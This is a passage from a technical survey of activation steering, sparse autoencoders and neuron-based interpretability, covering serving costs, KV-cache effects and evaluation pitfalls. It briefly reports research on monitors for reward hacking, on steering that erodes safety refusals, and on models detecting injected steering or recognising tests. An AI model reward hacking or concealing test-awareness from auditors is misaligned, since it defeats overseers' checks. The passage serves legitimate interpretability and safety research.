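*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* shows a similar difference. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions, and the words each neuron's output favours. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. AxBench found large differences among trained methods, so a builder should still compare a neuron with the best alternative for the task, including prompting.

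Choosing neurons requires no training, but it does require descriptions of hundreds of thousands of them. Such descriptions already exist for some models. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote them at low cost, and they scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

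Cammarata makes the strongest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who worked on the early research that made superposition influential, now thinks that the field misread its main evidence and that networks do not pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that, in the essay's audit of Qwen3 32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job and only 2 to 4% were arbitrary mixtures. It also reports that autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

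That last point is hard to reconcile with Templeton and colleagues' finding that most features they checked had no closely matching neuron. The models and methods differ, and nobody has yet run both analyses on the same network. A neuron can also be readable without being enough on its own to change the model's answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

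Steering with single neurons can be very sensitive to small numerical differences. The *Neuron Persona Library* added or subtracted the output direction of each of Qwen3 8B's 442,368 neurons, at up to 1.25 times the length of a typical activation, and asked the model who it was. In 4% of the replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Under strong steering, about a third of the replies changed when only the other requests in the batch changed. An operator who tests a strong edit on one request at a time could therefore see different behaviour on a busy server.

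### Choosing between them

If labelled examples exist, a probe is the best starting point for detection. Even Goodfire, which is interested in features and neurons, used trained probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) for a real-time monitor that detects models exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Sparse features are worth trying when the probe fails on real traffic, as in Goodfire's detector for Rakuten, or when the builder doesn't yet know which property to look for, as in OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment. Without labels, trying neurons first takes fewer resources, at least if the model's neurons already have descriptions.

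For steering, the builder should try a prompt first, then tune the strength of each candidate vector separately. Simple directions can also behave unexpectedly. Hewitt showed this with a vector whose effect depends on its strength, so even a clearly labeled vector should be tested at the strength the server will use.

| | Simple direction (probe or difference of means) | Sparse feature | Neuron |
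|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Examples with and without the property | None to train; labelled data greatly improves the choice of feature | None, but each neuron needs a description |
| Training cost | Low | High, unless a public dictionary exists | None |
| Run-time cost | One dot product or vector addition per layer | The same for one ReLU or JumpReLU feature; the whole encoder for TopK | Almost none to read; one vector addition to steer |
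| Detection | Best in AxBench | Poor with automatic labels, nearly as good as a probe with labelled selection | Better than keyword search, usually worse than trained classifiers |
| Steering | Weak in AxBench for a difference of means; optimised vectors do better | Weak with automatic labels; near LoRA for well-matched topics | About as good as trained methods in Shone and Dunlap's tests |
| Stability | Often needs refitting after fine-tuning | Rare TopK features can vanish under rewording; retraining gives different features | Fixed for a given model; strong pushes can depend on the batch |

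## Running steering and sparse features for many users at once

Adding a steering vector takes very little arithmetic. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so steering one layer takes 8,192 additions per token, while the model performs about 140 billion operations per token. Herbster and colleagues timed their three steering methods on this model by generating answers to 80 prompts one at a time.

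| Method | Time per token | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.9 ms | 141.7 GB |
| Constant push | 60.6 ms | 142.0 GB |
| Target steering | 60.8 ms | 142.0 GB |
| Mirror steering | 61.3 ms | 142.0 GB |

The times differ by about 1%, and the constant push was faster than no steering, so the differences are noise. Herbster and colleagues attribute the extra 0.3 GB to the vector and its statistics, but a single vector takes only 16 KB, so most of the increase probably has another cause.

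They make no claim about servers that handle many requests at once. Their software used Python hooks and took 61 milliseconds per token even without steering, about four times the 15 milliseconds that MLPerf's interactive test allows. A fixed delay of half a millisecond would be less than 1% of 61 milliseconds but 3% of 15. On a fast server, most of the overhead of steering comes from fitting the addition of the steering vector into the engine's optimised sequence of GPU operations.

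### Computing a new vector for each request

Some methods also add substantial computation. Jin and colleagues timed several on Gemma 2 2B, running one request at a time on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Method | Prefill | Each generated token | Parameters of the steering network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35 ms | 34 ms | – |
| Difference of means | 36 ms | 35 ms | None, only a stored vector |
| HyperSteer | 124 ms | 35 ms | 2.6 billion |
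| FLAS | 55 ms | 52 ms | 98 million |

HyperSteer runs a modified copy of the whole model to produce its steering vector, which makes prefill take 3.5 times as long. After that, it only adds the vector. FLAS uses a much smaller network but runs it three times for every token. HyperSteer is therefore faster overall for any answer longer than four tokens. An answer of 1,250 tokens would take about 43 seconds without steering, and FLAS would add another 22 seconds.

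Better software could make FLAS faster. Its network is about the size of one transformer layer, and Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so running it three times should add roughly 12% to the computation, but the measured slowdown was 52%. Jin and colleagues expect standard optimisations to reduce this to 25–30%. HyperSteer's main drawback is memory, since its 2.6 billion parameters take 5.2 GB in 16-bit numbers, about as much as the model it steers.

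*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) computes a new vector for each task an agent receives. The software finds eight similar past tasks, extracts a direction that separates good attempts from bad ones, and tests how strongly it can add that direction without changing the model's predictions too much. The usual alternative is to put written advice from similar tasks into the prompt. That advice lengthens prefill from 63 to 280 milliseconds, while building the vector and choosing its strength takes 208 milliseconds. With all steps included, both approaches take about 293 milliseconds to produce the first token.

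Afterwards, the vector has the advantage of taking up no space in the KV cache and adding no measurable delay to decoding. However, written step-by-step workflows scored higher on average than steering for all three models tested, and combining the two worked best. An instruction that never changes, such as the bank's request for formal letters, takes even less computation as text, because the server can compute its keys and values once and reuse them for every customer.

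### Different steering for each request in a batch

An engineer can write a vector addition into the model's code before the engine records its CUDA graphs. The graphs then repeat the addition at every step for every request in the batch, so the bank's formality vector would also change the answers of people who never asked for formal letters.

Origami, the system that Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, solves this with a bitmask, a small table in GPU memory with one bit for each combination of request and intervention. The recorded operation for intervention $k$ changes row $r$ of the batch to

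$$h'_r = h_r + m_{i(r),k}\,\alpha_k v_k,$$

where $i(r)$ is the request that the row belongs to and $m$ is its bit, 0 or 1. Take the earlier batch in which request A has row 0, B has rows 1 to 256 and C has row 257. If the formality bits are 1, 0 and 1, the operation changes rows 0 and 257 and leaves B's 256 rows alone. Before each step, the software rewrites the bits to match the new batch. The graph doesn't change, because it always reads the same memory address.

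Conditional steering works in a similar way. One operation writes a result for each token into GPU memory at layer 12, and operations at later layers read it and steer only where it is positive, without involving the CPU. The developer specifies what to read or change, at which layers, where in the layer, and under what condition. Origami then generates the code, and rejects any condition that depends on a layer at or after the one it controls.

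The developer also sets the order of interventions at the same layer, which can change the result. Suppose an activation has a component of 2.8 along some direction. One intervention adds 4 to that component, and another caps it at 1. The component ends at 1 if the cap runs last and at 5 if it runs first.

Setting a request's bit to 0 prevents the change but doesn't save time, because the GPU still runs the operation. To save time, an operator can switch the intervention off for everyone. Origami then disables the intervention's operations inside the recorded graphs, which takes microseconds. Restarting vLLM without the intervention would take 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3 32B, and requests in progress would lose their KV caches.

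Blum and colleagues tested nine applications, including steering, conditional refusal and probes, on models of 8 to 123 billion parameters with a full queue of requests. A single application reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%. Applications that changed every layer were the slowest, and a probe on one layer was among the fastest. Six applications together reduced the throughput of Llama 3.1 8B by 9.7%, close to the 10.5% that six separate losses of 1.84% would produce. When the team switched them off one by one, throughput returned to the level of ordinary vLLM.

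These tests measured only speed, and many used random vectors because no real ones existed for the model. Interventions inside a block can also slow inference slightly even after the operator switches them off, because they force Origami to split fused kernels, which it can't yet restore.

Origami can also supply the attention scores that FlashAttention discards. Its replacement kernel, FlashInspect, saves only scores above a threshold. A token's scores in one attention head sum to 1, so with a threshold of 0.1 at most ten earlier tokens can qualify, however long the text is. The kernel processes earlier tokens in blocks, so the total needed to compute the final scores is available only at the end. But a token's share of the running total can only shrink as more tokens are processed, so the kernel can immediately discard any token below the threshold. A final pass removes the candidates that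 fell below it later. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect added 4.9% to the time per token, compared with 22.7% for computing the scores a second time.

### Inside the CUDA graph or outside it

Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with Origami increased inter-token latency by 1.2% over ordinary vLLM. Adding the same vector with the research libraries NNsight and TransformerLens increased it by 154% and 443%. Most of the difference comes from running the model in eager mode, without CUDA graphs, so these figures reflect the libraries' speed more than the time steering itself takes.

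Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University built EasySteer, an extension of vLLM that can apply several vectors in one request and limit them to particular layers, positions or tokens. They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Adding a vector at all 28 layers reduced throughput by 6.5% in large batches and by 16% when the server handled one request at a time. With a single request, the delay was about 3 milliseconds per token. A fixed time to launch the steering operations at each step could explain the difference in throughput, since a large batch spreads that time over many tokens.

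Blum and colleagues measured much larger losses for EasySteer. Four methods, including conditional refusal, reduced throughput by 56 to 82% in eager mode. The two results probably differ because of their baselines. Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer with vLLM running CUDA graphs. Xu and colleagues don't say whether their baseline used graphs, and their sample code turns them off. If Xu and colleagues' baseline also ran in eager mode, their figures leave out the slowdown from running without graphs.

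A later version of EasySteer can steer with CUDA graphs on. For a single added vector, it puts the addition inside the full graph. For more complex interventions, it cuts the graph into pieces and runs Python code between them. SGLang uses a similar method for operations that a graph can't record. In a small example from its developers, the CPU launches work 12 times in eager mode, 4 times with a cut graph and once with a full graph.

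| How the intervention runs | What it can do | Throughput lost | Added inter-token latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasySteer, full graph | Add a single vector | Similar to Origami | Similar to Origami |
| EasySteer, cut graph | More complex steering | Up to 39% | Up to 68% |
| EasySteer, eager mode | Includes conditional steering | 56–82% | 148–510% |
| Origami | Includes conditional steering and probes | Up to 6% | Up to 8% |

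All the figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, but the cut-graph row comes from a test of simple steering and the last two rows from a test of four published methods. For a bank that needs only a formality vector, EasySteer's full-graph mode should be as fast as Origami. If the bank also needs a refusal vector that switches on for certain prompts, EasySteer has to use a slower mode.

Origami is still a prototype. It doesn't strictly separate the memory of different interventions, and it doesn't check whether a developer's own GPU code is safe to record in a graph. Blum and colleagues say a production system would need to do both. An engineer must also place the hooks by hand for each new model architecture.

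### The memory that a dictionary takes from users

A sparse autoencoder is far larger than a steering vector. With 65,536 features and activations of 4,096 numbers, the encoder and the decoder each have 268 million weights. In 16-bit numbers, the two together take

$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.07 \text{ GB},$$

so autoencoders for five layers take 5.4 GB. A server that only reads features needs just the encoder, which takes half as much. It still has to multiply each activation by all 268 million encoder weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that adds about 3.4% to the computation per token for one layer and 17% for five.

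Blum and colleagues measured overheads of this order when reading features on four models. An autoencoder on one layer increased inter-token latency by 2.6 to 9.1%. Autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8% and reduced throughput by up to 29.9%. Extra computation explains only part of the slowdown. The autoencoders also take memory from the KV cache, which limits how many requests the server can process at once.

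The effect on memory was clearest with Llama 3.1 70B on four A100 GPUs, where five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. The server processed about 35 requests at once with the autoencoders loaded and about 50 without them. The autoencoders used 46 GB across the four GPUs, enough to cache about 140,000 tokens at 320 KiB per token. Each request had a prompt of about 6,000 tokens and an answer of the same length, so it took up about 9,000 tokens of cache on average while it ran. The 46 GB could therefore have held about 15 more requests, which accounts for the difference.

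Turning off only the computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Giving the memory back to the KV cache raised it by another 20%. Moving the memory is difficult because a CUDA graph contains fixed addresses. Origami keeps the same addresses and changes which physical memory they refer to. It copies the dictionaries to the CPU's memory and attaches the freed GPU memory to a range of addresses reserved at the end of the KV cache.

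When the operator turns the autoencoders on again, Origami has to take the memory back from running requests. It interrupts the newest ones first, because they have the least text to recompute, and packs the remaining caches together. In the test, it interrupted 15 requests, while a simpler method would have interrupted every running request.

An operator can avoid most of this overhead by loading only the features in use. At this width, one ReLU or JumpReLU feature takes 16 KB and a hundred take 1.6 MB, compared with 1.07 GB for the whole dictionary. This works for a detector or an edit that uses known features. Searching live traffic for unexpected features requires the full encoder, as does using a TopK autoencoder. A bit in Origami's table doesn't free any memory, so an operator who reads features for only a few requests must still keep the whole encoder on the GPU. It is better to collect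 a sample of traffic for an hour and then switch the autoencoder off, or to run it on a separate machine.

### Steering that stays in the KV cache

A steered token continues to influence the answer through its entry in the KV cache, even after the server stops steering. Suppose the server changes a token's activation from $x$ to $x + \alpha v$. Leaving out the rescaling at the entrance to each block, the key that the next layer computes for that token changes from $W_K x$ to

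$$W_K x + \alpha W_K v,$$

where $W_K$ is the layer's key matrix. The value changes in the same way, and so do the keys and values in all later layers.

Experiments by Herbster and colleagues suggest how strong this effect can be. Steering only the answer's tokens restored far less of Llama's honesty than steering the prompt's tokens as well. The gap was smaller for compassion, where a constant push on the answer alone scored 62, compared with 78 for both. Steering the prompt can affect the answer only through stored keys and values, except at the answer's first token, which the model predicts directly from the end of the prompt. Much of the steering for honesty therefore worked through the cache.

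This causes a problem when a server reuses cached prompts across requests. The server normally looks up a cached prompt by its tokens, which are the same with and without steering. Suppose two of a company's assistants share a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, and only one is steered with a formality vector. If a steered request fills the cache first, the unsteered assistant's answers may become more formal. If an unsteered request fills it first, the steered assistant uses the unsteered cache, and the vector has less effect than it did in testing. Two requests with different steering strengths can't safely share a cache either.

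The simplest solution is to include the steering settings in the cache lookup, so that only requests with identical vectors, strengths and layers share a cached prefix. This uses more memory, because each setting needs its own copy. For Llama 3.3 70B, one copy of the 2,000-token prompt takes about 0.66 GB, so ten settings would take 6.6 GB. The keys and values below the steered layer are identical in all ten copies, but vLLM stores the cache in blocks that cover all layers, so the copies can't easily share that part. Origami doesn't yet support different interventions for requests with the same cached prefix. An operator who wants both prefix caching and different interventions would have to keep such requests apart, for instance by giving each steering setting its own server.

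Another solution is to steer only the text that follows the shared system prompt. All requests can then use the same copy of the prompt, but the steering may be weaker, so the operator has to choose its strength with the prompt unsteered.

In a conversation with several turns, the first answer becomes part of the prompt when the user sends a second message, and its stored keys and values still reflect the steering. If the server has deleted them to make room for other requests, it has to recompute them with the same steering on the same tokens. Otherwise the next answer will depend on how busy the server was.

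Likewise, disabling a faulty vector takes microseconds, but conversations in progress keep the altered keys and values until the server discards their caches and processes the text again. To check for leaks between users, an operator can send a steered request, then an unsteered one with the same prompt, and compare the second answer's token probabilities with those from a freshly started server. The probabilities should match apart from small rounding differences.

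## Measuring whether steering worked and what else it changed

A server can apply a steering vector to the right requests at full speed and still produce worse letters, so the operator has to compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts. The bank would measure the formality and fluency of its letters over a few hundred real requests. It would also test the model's general ability and check that steering hasn't changed other behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. It would then repeat the tests with random vectors, and again with a plain prompt, in place of the formality vector.

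### Random vectors, plain prompts and what to count

Adding any large vector to a model's activations changes some answers, and a few of the changes will look like improvements. Testers can estimate how many by using random vectors. They draw each number in the vector from a normal distribution, scale the result to the length of the steering vector, and add it at the same layer and tokens. One random vector could be unusually good or bad, so it is better to try about 20. A steering vector with no special effect would have only a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring highest among the 21.

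*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on 15 measures, which cover the target behaviour, language quality, task performance, and safety and reliability. On both models tested, no steering method had a better trade-off than prompting, and any that produced more of the target behaviour also caused more side effects. The target behaviour and side effects both generally increased with steering strength. The result depends on how the measures are weighted, so an operator who cares about only a few of them could rank the methods differently. AxBench counts only fluency and instruction following as side effects, so it can favour a method that causes other kinds of harm.

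The scoring method also affects how effective steering appears. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes an evaluation that uses the probabilities a model gives to texts, puts all behaviours on the same scale and includes meaningful baselines. By this standard, contrastive activation addition was less effective than earlier papers had reported. Probabilities make small changes easier to detect. For example, if steering raises the chance of a formal greeting from 50% to 60%, one sampled answer per prompt will barely show it. The bank should also measure whole answers, because those are what customers read.

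Asking a model about itself is a poor way to test whether steering changed its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models while the models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. The researchers extracted vectors with nine methods and applied each vector at the same strength in both situations. Largely separate directions controlled what the models said about risk and what they did, so a model that describes itself as more cautious after steering may take the same risks as before.

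### Why an average misleads

Suppose the bank tests two vectors on ten letters and rates formality from 0 to 100.

| Change in formality | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the letters | +8 | +20 |
| The other three letters | +8 | −20 |
| Average | +8 | +8 |
| Letters that became less formal | 0% | 30% |

The averages are equal, but vector B makes three letters in ten worse. Testers should therefore report the share of prompts whose ratings moved the wrong way. Ratings also vary between unsteered answers to the same prompt, so testers need several answers per prompt to tell a real change from chance. Gao's formula for false alarms also applies to this share. If none of 299 independent prompts moves the wrong way, the true share is below 1% with 95% confidence.

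Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, provided early evidence that this happens often. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about personality traits and opinions, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait:

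$$m(\lambda) = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is that answer, $y_-$ the other one and $\lambda$ the steering strength. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the question's steerability. If $m$ is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5 and steering works. If $m$ is 1, 0.7 and 0.2, the slope is −0.4, so steering makes the desired answer less likely.

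Every dataset contained some questions with negative slopes, meaning that steering moved the answers the wrong way. In several datasets, nearly half of the questions had negative slopes. The format of the questions was part of the cause, though in many datasets it explained only a small part of the variation. On a dataset about accepting correction, steering had more effect when the desired answer was labelled B, while on a dataset about knowing that one is a language model, it had more effect when the label was A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, so balancing alone doesn't prevent this.

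The team also added instructions for or against the behaviour to the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts mostly worked with the new ones too (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but their effect was weaker on average. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because operators usually steer toward something the model doesn't normally do.

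The study covered only two models and one kind of vector, and choosing between two letters is unlike writing a text. But Fan and colleagues also found uneven results in free-text answers, where the strengths that worked differed between prompts. Writing the training prompts differently doesn't solve the problem either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared seven types of training prompt. All had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between questions and was often the opposite of the intended one. No type was clearly best, and the seven often produced vectors that pointed in different directions, although they were meant to capture the same behaviour.

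Two measurements on the training activations help predict which vectors will be reliable. One is how well the positive and negative examples separate. The other, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the vector $v$ and the differences $d_i$ of the individual pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i \rVert \lVert v \rVert}.$$

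If two training pairs differ by (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the average difference is the vector (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.98. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same vector, but the agreement is only 0.45 because the vector describes neither pair well. Measuring agreement takes almost no computation, so a builder can use it to discard weak vectors before generating any text.

### Changes outside the target

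Steering can change how a model treats people without affecting its scores on ability tests. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered models to refuse harmful requests, show less bias or invent fewer facts, and measured the effects on other behaviours. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in every case, but steering refusal substantially changed nearly everything else the benchmark measures. Reducing invented facts usually had few side effects, though some versions of this steering caused large swings in implicit bias and political views in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Conditional steering did not prevent side effects in Llama 3.1 8B. An operator who checks only general ability would miss these changes. Checking only the targeted bias is also not enough, because Anthropic's 2024 study found that steering against one bias could increase another.

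Steering can also weaken a model's safety training as a side effect, even when its purpose is harmless.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, similarity between vectors predicted the results of steering poorly, and making vectors perpendicular did not eliminate interference. Comparing vectors is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing for side effects. Perpendicular vectors would not interfere if concepts were just directions, but later layers process the steered activation nonlinearly, so two directions that are separate at layer 15 can affect the same behaviour by layer 30.

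### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's experiments of November 2026 are the most direct challenge to the idea that a direction stands for a concept. In one, a single vector trained by gradient descent steers the model toward a different task at each of four strengths. One task is to answer in a negative tone. If a vector's length set only the intensity of a concept, a longer vector would just make the tone more negative. In the other experiment, the sum of two vectors steers the model toward a task unrelated to either. If features added up, the sum would have produced both original behaviours.

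A few neurons are enough to make a behaviour depend on strength in this way. Let $x$ be the strength of a push, and suppose that a later layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3).$$

The result is 0 at strength 1, 1 at strength 2, and 0 again at strengths 3 and 4. A behaviour that depends on this value appears at strength 2 and disappears at higher strengths. Another set of neurons could respond only at strength 4. This is a toy example, but every layer of a transformer has thousands of neurons that training can combine in such ways.

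One objection is that Hewitt found strange vectors by searching for them, and that a vector made from the average activations on formal and casual letters may behave more simply. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call such averages, or the directions of a sparse autoencoder, more natural than trained vectors, which often steer better and with less damage to quality. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define it precisely. Until someone does, his result is best read as proof that strange vectors exist, not as an estimate of how often an ordinary vector has different effects at different strengths.

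In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether ordinary steering vectors contain the concepts they are meant to represent. He used sparse autoencoders to break down vectors for 950 concepts, made by four methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B, into features. If a vector contained its concept, the matching feature should have been among the strongest. It was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. This supports Hewitt, but less strongly than the number suggests, because most of the concepts came from AxBench, where the automatic feature labels were often wrong. A vector could therefore contain the right concept while Shukla looked for the wrong feature.

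Steering and probing can work even if the stronger theory is false. Hewitt accepts that both work well and that some directions may be linear. But his experiments show that an operator who has tested a vector at strengths 2 and 6 can't assume that the effect at strength 4 will fall between the effects at those two strengths.

### A good detector that doesn't fix the answer

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used medical messages to test whether pushing a model's activations toward the right answer corrects errors that a probe can find. In 144 of their 400 cases, the patient needed urgent help. Qwen2.5 7B recognised 65 of these (45%) in its written answers, while a linear probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

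The team then tried to correct the missed cases. For Qwen, they built a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations on hazards it had caught and on hazards it had missed. They also clamped 20 sparse features related to hazards. A second model, Steerling 8B, passes its computations through thousands of named medical concepts, which the team could set directly.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
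|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector at strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

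Correcting 17 of Steerling's 85 misses is little evidence that steering the hazard concepts worked, because random concepts did at least as well. The hazard concepts also gave their best result when switched off, which should have made the model miss more. The steering vector at strength 10 was the only intervention in the table with a net benefit, but it left three quarters of the misses uncorrected. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength.

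The gap between the probe's 98% AUROC and Qwen's 45% detection rate is smaller than it looks, because AUROC measures ranking, not detection. The probe may also have recognised where a case came from. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 83%. The scoring of Qwen's answers was also too strict, because it searched for keywords and missed advice such as contacting the patient's doctor. A better scoring method raises Qwen's detection rate to 73%. About 40 of its 79 recorded misses were therefore correct answers with different wording, which no intervention could have corrected.

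The sparse-feature result is weak evidence against steering with such features. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, about five times as many as Anthropic's far larger dictionaries use. Clamping the features changed none of the outputs, which they attribute to later layers compensating for the edit. But the edit also replaced each activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which alone should have changed at least a few words. It is just as plausible that the hook meant to apply the edit never took effect.

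Even the best result may be too optimistic, because the team calculated and tested the steering vector on the same 144 hazards. The effect would probably be smaller on new cases. The table also leaves out harmless cases. A model that called every message urgent would correct all 79 misses and keep all 65 detections, so a builder needs to count new false alarms before concluding that steering improved the model.

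Despite these problems, the main lesson holds that detecting hazards well in the activations did not make steering good at correcting the model's errors. The direction that best detected hazards had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separated the hazards the model caught from those it missed. Because the probe's detection did work, Basu and colleagues suggest using it as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

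### Answers that return to the question

Steering can also stop working partway through an answer, even though the server keeps adding the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 0 for the first, though it included a stray reference to optics.

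Researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers. Recovery was most common when steering was slightly weaker than the adjusted strength. Stronger steering made the text repetitive, and much weaker steering left little to correct.

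Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model start again, so the restarts can be explained without assuming that it detected the intrusion in its own activations. In a control, the same model continued the off-topic openings without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

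The text after a restart is harder to explain. The team took 447 successful recoveries and scored how relevant the answer stayed under continued steering:

| Text before the scored part | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of the same length as the correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage helps the model stay on topic, but this accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance to the vector, or the model's own correction may be a more useful text to continue from. The comparison also favours the model's own restarts, because the team selected only those that succeeded.

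Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not reduce recoveries. This is some evidence that the 26 features contribute to self-correction, but their labels are too mixed to identify a clear mechanism. Instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt told Llama to stop and return to the subject whenever it strayed, restarts rose to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. A system prompt that tells an assistant to stay on topic could therefore work against a steering vector, so the two need to be tested together.

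The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the problem will grow as models become better at recognising mistakes in their own text. They may recover from weak steering, while strong steering will still damage their abilities, so the range of useful strengths would shrink. This is mostly a conjecture so far. The five models differ in training as well as size, and Herbster and colleagues had no trouble making the same 70-billion-parameter Llama far more honest. Steering toward an irrelevant topic also creates an obvious mistake for the model to notice, while making a letter more formal does not. However, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they may have missed silent recoveries.

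### Can a model report that it is being steered?

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic introduced a test called concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experimenter adds a vector for some concept and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false reports when nothing was injected.

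The answer to a yes-or-no question is easy to misinterpret, because the vector might make the model say yes to anything. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors before unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Positive results from small models mean little without this control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say yes in general, even to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this confounded the model's apparent detection of the vectors.

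Reporting an injection and naming the concept also seem to be different abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) compared steering both the prompt and the answer with steering only the prompt. The models reported an injection about equally often, but they named the right concept far less often when the steering stopped before the answer, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Some of the correct names were probably an ordinary effect of steering, since a vector for "cat" makes a model write about cats whether or not the model has detected the injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by generating no text under steering. Its experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, indicate that models can detect injections into earlier text, which leave traces in the KV cache.

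Models detect steering much more reliably when trained to do so. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report steering, and the best detected 95.5% of injections of concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. The less a vector made by another method resembled the training vectors, the harder it was to detect. Training did not help the models resist steering, and on PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering affected them 4 to 25 percentage points more than before training. They also complied with more harmful requests, even without steering.

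Operators can't rely on a model's report instead of checking the hook, because Claude models that weren't trained to detect injections missed four in five. The findings matter more to auditors, who sometimes steer a model to suppress signs that it recognises a test. They can't assume that the model has no information about the steering, particularly if its training included similar experiments.

### Signs of failure and how to find them

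| Sign of failure | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The vector never took effect | Compare activations and token probabilities with steering on and off |
| Some prompts move the wrong way | Generate several answers per prompt and report the share that got worse |
| Any push would have done the same | Try about 20 random vectors of equal length |
| An instruction would do as well | Put the request in the prompt and repeat every measurement |
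| The vector depends on the answer format | Swap A and B, or yes and no, then test free text |
| The effect disappears with another prompt | Use the service's real system prompts, including some that pull the other way |
| The behaviour changes with strength | Test every strength the server will use, and every combination of vectors |
| The text becomes repetitive | Count repeated phrases in full-length answers and long conversations |
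| The answer returns to its old behaviour | Score the beginning and the end separately |
| The model describes itself differently but acts the same | Measure what it does in a task |
| Corrections come with new errors | Count lost correct answers and false alarms on harmless cases |
| Knowledge or reasoning gets worse | Ask questions with checkable answers |
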